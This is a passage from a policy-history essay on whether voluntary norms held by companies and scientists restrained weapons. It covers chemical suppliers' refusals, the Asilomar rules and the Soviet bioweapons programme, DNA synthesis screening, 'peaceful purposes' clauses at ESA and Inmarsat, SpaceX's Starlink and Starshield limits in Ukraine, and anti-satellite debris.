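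Companies gave up very little business by supporting the ban, since most of the big ones had already decided that nerve gas was not worth making. They stood to lose more if the United States stayed out, because the convention requires its members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that US companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the convention. Chemists and companies seem to have opposed a ban when the military was an important customer, as in the 1920s, and supported one when it was not.

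The industry also helped shape the inspections. Will Carpenter, a former vice-president of Monsanto, represented the association to the US government during the negotiations and later became vice-chairman of the OPCW's scientific advisory board. In *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* (1999), Carpenter reported that the board wanted inspectors to use the simplest and least intrusive methods that would do the job. Inspectors were analysing fewer chemical samples than planners had foreseen. Such inspections are easier on honest companies, but they may also make cheating easier.

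Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, Mobay and Occidental could base a refusal only on their own policies. A government that has joined the convention cannot lawfully make nerve gas, so a company asked to supply the ingredients can cite the law when it refuses. This protection applies only to weapons the treaty covers, so it would not have helped a company reluctant to make napalm, which burns people instead of poisoning them.

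### Keeping out of the work and stopping the weapon

The government could have used the Defense Production Act in all four American cases, but it is known to have done so only against Thompson.

| Company and date | Company's position | Could the military go elsewhere? | Direction of US policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson, 1967 | Did not want the work | Partly, but it wanted more suppliers | Towards a larger war | Thompson had to supply |
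| Dow, 1965–69 | Would supply what soldiers needed | Yes, by 1969 | Continued use of napalm | Dow's contract ended and another company took over |
| Most large chemical companies, 1985 | Not interested | Yes | Towards new nerve gas | They stayed out and production resumed |
| Mobay and Occidental, 1990 | Company rules forbade the sale | Not easily | Away from chemical weapons | They did not have to sell, and the programme ended |

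A company could refuse work its government wanted, as happened in 1985, but only because other companies were willing to do it. Refusing protected the companies' reputations but did not stop the weapon. When officials wanted a particular supplier badly enough during an expanding war, they overrode its refusal.

Mobay and Occidental come closest to a test of bargaining power. They were hard to replace, no law required them to refuse, and they had a stated rule that they did not abandon for money. This counts against the idea that a pledge without legal backing collapses as soon as a military asks a company to break it. But the standoff lasted only months before the agreement with Moscow ended the demand. If the Army had run out of thionyl chloride in 1985, when the administration was pushing hard for new weapons, the Commerce Department might well have ordered the sale.

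None of these companies denied the military something that the government remained determined to have. But four cases from one country are weak evidence that no company could. The 1990 case suggests that a refusal can gain strength when forcing a sale would undermine the government's own diplomacy. The administration had spent months telling foreign companies not to sell the same chemical it wanted from American companies.

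## Whether biologists' safety rules restrained state weapons programmes

Molecular biologists acted earlier in a technology's development than Mobay and Occidental, which refused to sell a chemical that the Army already knew how to use. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with a technique that was barely a year old. Scientists complied, and the resulting safety rules still govern laboratories today. But by 1974 the Soviet Union had already decided to build weapons with the same kind of biology.

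### The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that could cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to object that the engineered bacteria might spread to people, and Berg eventually dropped the plan. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to splice DNA, and scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that these callers often had not thought about the dangers at all.

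In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The second was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The letter also urged caution, but not a pause, in joining other animal DNA to plasmids.

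The pause was to last until an international conference could assess the risks. More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed on the principles that researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design and that its strength should match the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from careful work at an ordinary bench to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers sorted experiments into four tiers of risk, each with its own level of containment.

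An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules the next day. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to Talbot, an NIH official, they assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. For some experiments, a laboratory could choose between a more secure building and a weaker bacterium. The guidelines bind every institution that receives NIH money. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies without NIH money have followed them voluntarily. The NIH later relaxed many of the rules, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

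### Why scientists kept to the pause

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of what the episode could teach people working on AI risk, reports that everyone adhered to the moratorium. Even James Watson, who had signed the letter and soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so, campaigned to end the pause rather than defying it. However, nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light.

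Grace lists the small size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that mattered. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for the work. A newcomer often had to ask an established scientist for a virus or an enzyme, as the calls to Berg show, so the people who wanted the pause also controlled some of the supplies. In the United States, most of these laboratories depended on NIH money. The pause was also a small sacrifice for scientists, because it covered only two types of experiment and lasted about seven months. Anyone who broke it would have gained a short lead and could not have published the results without admitting the breach.

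Scientists also feared legal liability and government regulation. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers explained that researchers could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience". Many participants hoped that their own rules would keep the government from imposing stricter ones. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Heritier and Eckert found that industries had less reason to keep their promises once the threat of legislation had passed. Biologists still had a reason to follow the rules, because the NIH could withdraw their grants.

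These pressures have little effect on a secret weapons programme. A defence ministry has its own laboratories and money, doesn't need to publish, and can protect its staff from lawsuits. It may still want good containment. In 1937 the deputy director of the main Soviet germ weapons institute caught plague during an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. Soviet officials took the accident seriously enough to move the institute to an island, but it continued its weapons research there.

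### How weapons came off the agenda

Some biologists did want a rule against weapons. Just before the conference, one of its working groups, which included the microbiologist Richard Novick, wrote that military applications were perhaps the greatest danger of altering microbes. The group called for a treaty prohibiting the making of such organisms for any military purpose, and wanted the conference to include this call in its final declaration.

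The organisers of the Asilomar meeting refused to address biological warfare there. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that David Baltimore, opening the meeting on their behalf, said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". In the final session, participants asked why the working group's statement was missing. Baltimore replied that the organisers had left it out deliberately, because people disagreed about whether the question was practical or philosophical. Several had argued that it concerned the right to free inquiry.

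Nearly everyone accepted Berg's compromise that nobody should do a certain class of experiments with the containment then available. The original objection had been to the purpose of the experiments, but the compromise did not mention weapons. It addressed only the risk of accidents, and it allowed that better containment might make the experiments acceptable.

The organisers also had reason to think that diplomats were dealing with the problem. In *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) writes that fear of deliberate misuse was fading by the early 1970s because the superpowers were negotiating a ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference. But at least one organiser, Baltimore, did not know what it covered. Shortly after Asilomar, he remarked at another meeting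 that a treaty against biological warfare would be a good idea. An official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency telephoned to say that the 1972 convention already covered new biological weapons.

Cobb criticises the organisers for avoiding the subject of weapons, one of the most significant implications of the technology. Cobb also points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons. The archives contain no sign that anyone invited Meselson, whose knowledge might have made the discussion better informed. But the organisers had four days to win agreement on containment and nearly failed, and a dispute about weapons could have prevented them from agreeing on safety rules at all.

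### The Soviet decision came first

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 1969–71 | Soviet leaders decide to build weapons using genetic engineering |
| 1971 | A secret Soviet edict orders the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation |
| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 1972 | Berg's group reports the first DNA spliced from different organisms |
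| July 1974 | Berg and colleagues call for the moratorium |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference |
| March 1975 | The convention comes into force |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines |

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the dates of the Soviet decision, drawing on a long history of the programme by Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. If these dates are right, Soviet leaders made the decision before anyone had reported splicing DNA from different organisms, so Asilomar cannot have given them the idea and a stronger statement there could not have stopped them.

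The Soviet Union had been developing germ weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that military commanders considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant. Soviet biology also lagged, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

Zilinskas credits the programme's revival to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who rose quickly in the Soviet Academy of Sciences and became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Ovchinnikov probably concluded that only a military programme would bring in enough money to catch up with Western biology. He reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, modelling the letter on a 1938 memorandum that had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons.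 People also remember him saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists said he had no personal interest in germ warfare.

American chemists had campaigned for gas in the 1920s partly because the Army supported their work. Ovchinnikov seems to have gone further by creating military demand where there was little. Scientists, then, did not always hold back an eager military. Ovchinnikov's role is less certain than the programme's existence, because the official documents are still secret and most of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had no access to top-level decisions. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who described the memorandum, had only heard about it from friends.

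Biopreparat hid weapons work behind a civilian industry that made drugs and other biological products. By the early 1990s the whole Soviet complex employed more than 60,000 people, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). It stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax spores and tens of tons of other agents, including smallpox and plague. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, puts Biopreparat's cost over its first fifteen years at no less than 1.5 billion roubles, which was modest compared with nuclear weapons research.

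Zilinskas lists fifteen agents that the programme turned into weapons during this second phase, including Marburg virus and several livestock diseases. Soviet scientists also inserted genes into plague bacteria to make them resistant to common antibiotics. Giving bacteria new resistance genes was the first type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone.

Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the scientists the Soviet Union sent to Asilomar were involved in its weapons programme. The programme evidently continued after the four days of safety discussions there.

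### Why Nixon made the opposite choice

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years, apart from some shellfish toxin that CIA officers kept.

According to the National Research Council, officials had three main reasons for ending the US biological weapons programme. Biological weapons might threaten large populations as seriously as nuclear weapons, with no reliable defence. They could be much cheaper and simpler to make, so more countries could use them to threaten Americans. And the US programme was developing methods that others could easily copy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme, notes that Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work had produced results.

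These reasons are mostly self-interested. A country with nuclear weapons had little need of a germ weapon, but poorer enemies might find one very useful. Nixon's decision therefore fits the usefulness explanation better than the stigma explanation. Scientists still had some influence, since Meselson was a friend of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. But Meselson worked by persuading officials, and the decision came more than four years before biologists agreed on any rules for recombinant DNA.

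The Soviet Union is a problem for the usefulness explanation. It also had nuclear weapons and reason to fear that poorer enemies would copy its methods, but its leaders chose to expand their programme at almost the same time. How useful a weapon looks seems to depend partly on who advises the government, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had promised a weapon that did not exist yet.

Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe that the Americans had ended theirs. The KGB told weapons scientists that US research was continuing and that the Soviet Union therefore had to continue too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former US weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit had been superficial. Senior intelligence officials probably knew that the American programme had ended, according to Zilinskas, but they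 may not have passed this on. Smirnov, who wanted a larger programme, had a strong motive to encourage the doubts.

### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for peaceful or protective purposes and has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspectors would have struggled anyway, because the work's legality often depends on its purpose. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb. A scientist who makes plague resistant to antibiotics might be testing new treatments. Large stocks of anthrax spores are much harder to explain, but outsiders had no right to look for them.

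In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, one of the world's best-informed campaigners against germ weapons, found this plausible for years, but changed his mind after leading an investigation there in the early 1990s. By then Pasechnik had defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin had publicly admitted the offensive programme in 1992. Zilinskas says that only these revelations made the treaty's weaknesses widely understood.

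The original Soviet decision came before the treaty, so the treaty's lack of inspection did not cause it. But Zilinskas thinks Soviet leaders went ahead partly because they had a high chance of keeping the programme secret. If the treaty had provided for inspectors, they could not have signed it and kept the programme without a much greater risk of exposure. Inspectors did not find all of Syria's chemical weapons, but a few dozen bombs are easier to hide than an industry with tens of thousands of workers.

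Attempts to establish inspections to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. In September 1992 Russia promised to give American and British officials access to its military biological institutes, but it did not keep the promise. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have said that the Soviet programme was only defensive. Negotiators also spent years on an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

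Imperiale and Casadevall take a more favourable view of the treaty, noting that there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. The treaty may not have had much to do with this, however. Former Soviet scientists believed their weapons were meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war or in a war with China, and neither war took place. The ban on making biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, and the norm against using them has not faced as hard a test.

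### Biologists return to the question of weapons

In 1980 members of the convention confirmed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. American military interest in the technique was growing, according to Cobb. In 1982 Novick and the Harvard microbiologist Richard Goldstein tried again to add a weapons ban to the biologists' own rules, proposing that the NIH guidelines prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. The NIH's advisory committee declined to add the ban, largely because the convention already prohibited such weapons.

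The committee's concern was reasonable, because a ban worded differently from the treaty could have created doubt about what the treaty meant. But the treaty bound governments, and the United States did not make it a federal crime for individuals to develop biological weapons until 1990. Before then, a ban in the guidelines would have let the NIH withdraw funding from an institution that took part in weapons work. It would have put little pressure on a military laboratory with its own budget and none on Biopreparat.

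About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, and weapons were one of the main themes. They drafted 27 "entreaties" rather than voting on one statement, and each entreaty needed support from at least a tenth of those attending. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one condemned the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Yousif Shamoo, a Rice biologist, argued that breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention had made a new condemnation necessary.

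This corrected the omission of 1975, but an entreaty needed only about 30 supporters to be published, and nobody has to follow it. Cobb, who joined the discussions on biological warfare, reports that participants often condemned weapons but said little about "gain of function" research, in which virologists give viruses new abilities to find out how dangerous they could become. Outsiders would find it hardest to tell defence from weapons development in areas like this one, so by avoiding it the participants left out much of the practical problem.

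Participants also discussed a recent failure of a voluntary limit. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences, had left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of its release, someone had trained it on the missing data and posted the altered model online. The developers had kept to their limit, but because they had published the model, they could not stop others from removing that limit.

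### When security agencies want the same rule

Security agencies have supported one voluntary norm in biology, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories can send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. Leading suppliers agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009.

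Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids makes it harder for a terrorist to build a virus but barely restricts the armed forces, whose laboratories can order as legitimate customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that politicians of both US parties support screening on national security grounds and that the industry wants binding requirements. Such requirements make commercial sense for the industry because a company that screens bears costs that its competitors can avoid. A law would hold all companies to the same minimum standard, which they struggle to enforce among themselves.

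Even with this support, progress was slow. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and the government did not publish a new policy until 5 November 2026, seventeen years after the companies' agreement. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

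Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but quickly found gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 bases, the units of the genetic code. Someone could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee much of the system without a matching increase in its budget.

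The largest gap is that researchers without federal money can still buy DNA from any supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the rules to them. The NIH guidelines have had the same limitation since 1976, though companies chose to follow those. Many suppliers may screen orders without a law if most of their customers require it, but a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny will look for suppliers that don't.

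*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and another for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these targets would make an attack by a small group harder but would do little to restrain a government. A state that wants biological weapons can make its own DNA and decide which of its laboratories count as legitimate customers.

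## What happened to peaceful-use and debris norms in space

Governments with satellites have largely been free to decide what counts as peaceful, much as a government that makes its own DNA can decide which of its laboratories count as legitimate. Since the 1960s, governments have promised the peaceful use of space in treaties and agency charters, while armed forces have come to depend on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets. Governments seldom admit to breaking such a promise and usually argue that their activities are peaceful. Anti-satellite tests are harder to explain away, because a shattered satellite leaves fragments that other countries can track by radar.

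### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive"

In 1958, the year after Sputnik's launch, the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to discuss banning military uses of space and, under the same agenda item, closing military bases on foreign territory. *Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* recounts that the United States instead proposed a programme of international cooperation. The United States was already working on satellites to photograph Soviet missile sites, so it needed a definition of "peaceful" that allowed them.

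*The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003) sets out the legal argument for the American reading. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow the UN Charter in space. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence, and a state can hardly defend itself without preparing to. A military satellite is therefore lawful as long as nobody uses it for aggression. The treaty's "peaceful purposes" clause also covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, not orbits around the Earth.

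Gantt also cites what states did. The permanent agreement of Intelsat, an international organisation that carried telephone calls by satellite, came into force in 1973. It barred "military purposes" from certain specialised services but not from ordinary public traffic. Military calls travelled with everyone else's, and operators could not tell them apart. Gantt infers that the members accepted military use if it was not aggressive. But they may equally have tolerated it because nobody could filter it out.

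Persoz (2023) objects that the newer reading makes the principle redundant, because the UN Charter already forbids aggression everywhere and a clause that forbids only aggression in space adds nothing. Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, in *Peaceful Purposes*, still describe the phrase as ambiguous and sometimes contested, but the American reading has prevailed in practice. A War on the Rocks article quotes the US Space Force's doctrine of June 2020, which acknowledges "that the use of space is for peaceful purposes". Under the American reading, this acknowledgment does not prevent the Space Force from training to fight in space.

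### Inmarsat's warships

Inmarsat began in 1979 as an intergovernmental organisation that provided satellite communications for ships, especially those in distress. Article 3 of its founding convention says that it "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes" (copy held by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). At first the organisation took this seriously. Auckenthaler (1995), its general counsel, writes in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress calls, safety messages and other humanitarian purposes.

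By 1995 Inmarsat had changed its policy, though not the wording of its convention, to let peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces use the system if they were acting under the UN Security Council, even while they were fighting. Amending the convention would have required ratification by two-thirds of the member states, whose national operators also had to hold two-thirds of the investment. An earlier amendment to let Inmarsat serve aircraft had taken four years to ratify, and another for land vehicles had been waiting for more than six. Auckenthaler does not say that these delays explain the new policy on warships, but they show why an organisation might prefer to reinterpret a clause rather than amend it.

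The new reading was still narrower than the American one because it did not cover a navy fighting without the Security Council's approval. Anyone could check whether the Council had approved. Eight years later, Gantt cautiously wrote only that naval use of Inmarsat could suggest a "non-aggressive" interpretation.

A private company took over Inmarsat's satellites in 1999, and armed forces became important customers. The intergovernmental organisation survived as a small body, IMSO, that makes sure ships can still call for help. Its current convention (IMSO, 2024) still contains the promise to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, but that promise now binds IMSO, which has no satellites for a navy to use.

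### The European Space Agency takes on defence work

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a similar clause. Under Article II of its convention, reproduced by the FCDO (1981), Britain's foreign ministry, the agency's purpose is to promote cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". In 2002 people connected with ESA disagreed about what these words meant. Finabel (2024), a European military research body, reports that ESA's director general, Antonio Rodotà, said the convention ruled out any military activity. Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, said the phrase had lost its Cold War meaning and now "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'".

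Poncelet's reading gradually prevailed. A paper published by UNOOSA (2018), the UN's space office, says lawyers should interpret ESA's clause in the light of the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty, which tends to support the American argument. But ESA continued to present itself as civilian until November 2025, when ministers from its 23 member states, meeting in Bremen, funded a programme called European Resilience from Space. According to the Council of the European Union's *ESA European Resilience from Space (ERS) Programme* (2026), it will combine Earth observation, secure communications and navigation to supply data quickly for defence and civil uses. The first demonstration satellites should fly by 2028.

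Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) reported that ESA's ministers had approved €1.35 billion for the initiative. Payload's *ESA keeps the door open for more defense funding* reported that ESA had secured €1.2 billion and hoped for at least another €250 million from defence ministries. ESA kept subscriptions open for a year to give those ministries time to contribute. By mid-2026, according to de Selding's *Paperwork done, European Defence Agency ISR constellation requirements to be delivered*, the European Defence Agency was about to send ESA a list of what military users wanted.

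In a press release after the Bremen meeting, ESA (2025) called its mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change. A few months later it told the journalist Andrew Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" read the clause as forbidding only aggression. Rodotà's answer in 2002 shows that the reading had not been consistent, though ESA's two statements are compatible if the clause always allowed defence work and ESA chose not to do it. In *Europe in Space*, Parsonson quotes the space lawyer Sarah Madden, who dates ESA's broader interpretation back at least twenty years and thinks it legally sound because the member states vote for the programmes.

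That is also why the clause was easy to stretch. The states that could have objected were paying for the new work. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that norms are in most danger when someone attacks their core claims, but nobody said that ESA should stop being peaceful. A series of agreed interpretations had much the same effect without a dispute.

The timing supports the usefulness explanation. For decades European governments could get military satellites through national programmes or from the United States, so keeping ESA civilian did little to limit them. By 2025 they were worried about Russian threats to their satellites and trusted the United States less. Members' pledges reflected these concerns, exceeding ESA's request for the programme's Earth observation element (€166 million against €100 million) but falling short of its plan for human and robotic exploration (just over €2.9 billion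 against €3.7 billion).

### SpaceX's limits in Ukraine

A company can write and change its own terms of service, though it can't reinterpret a treaty. SpaceX began sending Ukraine terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet network, shortly after Russia invaded in February 2022. Ukraine's army soon used them to communicate with its units and guide attack drones.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, imposed some of the first limits on Ukraine's military use of Starlink. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request for coverage to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in Crimea because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Around the same time, he ordered engineers to cut coverage over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters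 reports*, which relied on three unnamed people.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that military communications were acceptable but offensive use was not, and that the standard customer agreement restricted it. SpaceX had taken technical steps to limit offensive use, but Shotwell declined to describe them. She also admitted to SpaceNews that the company had not thought about such use before sending the terminals.

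Shotwell said that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized". Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out that SpaceX had signed an agreement with the US Army in May 2020 to explore battlefield uses. Later that year Starlink played a key part in an Army experiment aimed at finding and hitting targets faster. The company's objection was evidently narrower than Shotwell made it sound. SpaceX may have objected to escalation in this particular war, or to having a civilian service it had donated turned into part of a weapon.

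The limits worked because SpaceX ran the network and could see where terminals were and cut them off, whereas Anthropic could not observe how the Pentagon used its models. Ukraine also had no substitute of comparable quality. Under the bargaining view, a supplier should get its way in these conditions, and for a time SpaceX did.

### Starshield and the speed cap of 2026

The American military responded by buying more from SpaceX. Musk had been under no military contract when he refused the Crimea request. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract whose terms it kept secret, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms SpaceX deal for Ukraine Starlink services* (2023). The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, later concluded that future contracts should state that the military might use what it bought in war, Fortune (2023) reported. More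 than two years after that, Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" clauses applied a broader version of the same idea to AI.

That September, a Space Force contract for Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, became public. Musk wrote that the US government would own Starshield and the Pentagon would control it, while Starlink remained a civilian network and "not a participant to combat", as The Verge Today reported. SpaceX's limit on Starlink stayed in place, but Starshield was a bypass in the sense used earlier. It was an unusual one because the company that had set the limit also built and sold the bypass. By December 2024 Pentagon contracts covered Starshield service for 3,000 terminals in Ukraine, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024). In August 2026 SpaceX put its Starshield contracts with the US government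 at more than $6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026).

The arrangement was supposed to settle who decided, but on the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones and vehicles began to lose their connection. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reported that troops had no warning and had to cancel combat missions. Within two days the terminals worked again at up to 160 kilometres per hour. *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that SpaceX caps drones on ordinary Starlink at about the same speed.

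Nobody accepted responsibility for restricting Ukraine's access to Starshield. Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided such limits (Xinhua, *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions*, 2026). Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that President Trump had asked for it (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). People familiar with the matter then told CBS News that Musk had made the decision (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

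Full speed returned on 24 October. Musk now said that SpaceX had "simply enforced" its terms (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He said Ukraine had used civilian Starlink "for offensive drone strikes to kill people" (Hearn, 2026, *Starlink Lifts Restrictions on Ukraine, President Zelensky Says*), which Ukrainian officials disputed (Scripps News, 2026, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*). Musk's explanations may not conflict, because one was about Starshield and the other about Starlink. But by 12 November the cap on Starshield was back (Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*), and SpaceX told President Zelensky that there was no restriction, only a technical issue.

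*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) cites two soldiers who said in mid-November that the speed cap was still in force. The cap roughly halved the top speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, including interceptors that ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones, a clearly defensive use. SpaceX said it objected to offensive use, but a speed limit applies equally to an interceptor over Kyiv and a drone flying to a Russian depot. A technical control is easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, but it may block uses that the rule would allow.

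The published evidence does not establish whether the White House or Musk ordered the cap. If the White House did, it used a supplier's ability to restrict a service as a tool of foreign policy, at a time when Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. If Musk did, SpaceX was still setting limits on a service that he had said the government controlled. Senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role, but Ukraine, which depended on the service, could not find out whose rule it was supposed to follow.

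### Satellite pictures that companies withheld

Companies that sell satellite images have also restricted sales, usually because a government wanted them to. In October 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan taken by Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. The government could have used its licensing powers to order the satellite's owner, Space Imaging, to stop selling them, but buying the rights was quicker and gave news organisations no order to challenge in court.

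In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. Maxar, whose satellites took many of the images, confirmed the suspension, which ended within days. During the 2026 war with Iran, another American company, Planet Labs, first delayed releasing its images of the region. In April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request.

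These companies needed American licences and earned much of their money from American agencies, so a request from Washington was hard to refuse, and none of them was defending a norm of its own. Outsiders use commercial pictures to check what armed forces say about their strikes, so a government that can have the pictures withheld during a war can weaken the verification that other limits depend on.

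### Debris guidelines and four tests

Fragments in orbit travel at more than seven kilometres per second, fast enough for a piece the size of a marble to disable a satellite. How long they stay up depends mainly on height. At 250 kilometres, air drag brings most of them down within weeks. At 500 kilometres that takes years, and at 850 kilometres it can take a century or more. A collision also throws some fragments into higher orbits than the satellite they came from, so even a low-altitude anti-satellite test can leave some debris that stays up longer.

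In 2002 a committee of the main space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China and India, agreed on guidelines to limit debris. Operators should avoid shedding parts, prevent old rockets from exploding, clear satellites out of crowded orbits after use, and avoid destroying satellites on purpose. A UN committee adopted a similar set in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Both sets are voluntary, and both make an exception for intentional break-ups at altitudes low enough for the fragments to fall quickly.

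| Test | Target and approximate altitude | Fragments tracked | What became of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, January 2007 | Fengyun-1C, a weather satellite, 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most were still in orbit in the mid-2020s |
| United States, February 2008 | USA-193, a failed spy satellite, 250 km | About 175 | All had fallen by late 2009 |
| India, March 2019 | Microsat-R, 280 km | About 130 | The last fell in 2022 |
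| Russia, November 2021 | Cosmos 1408, an old spy satellite, 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most had fallen by 2024 |

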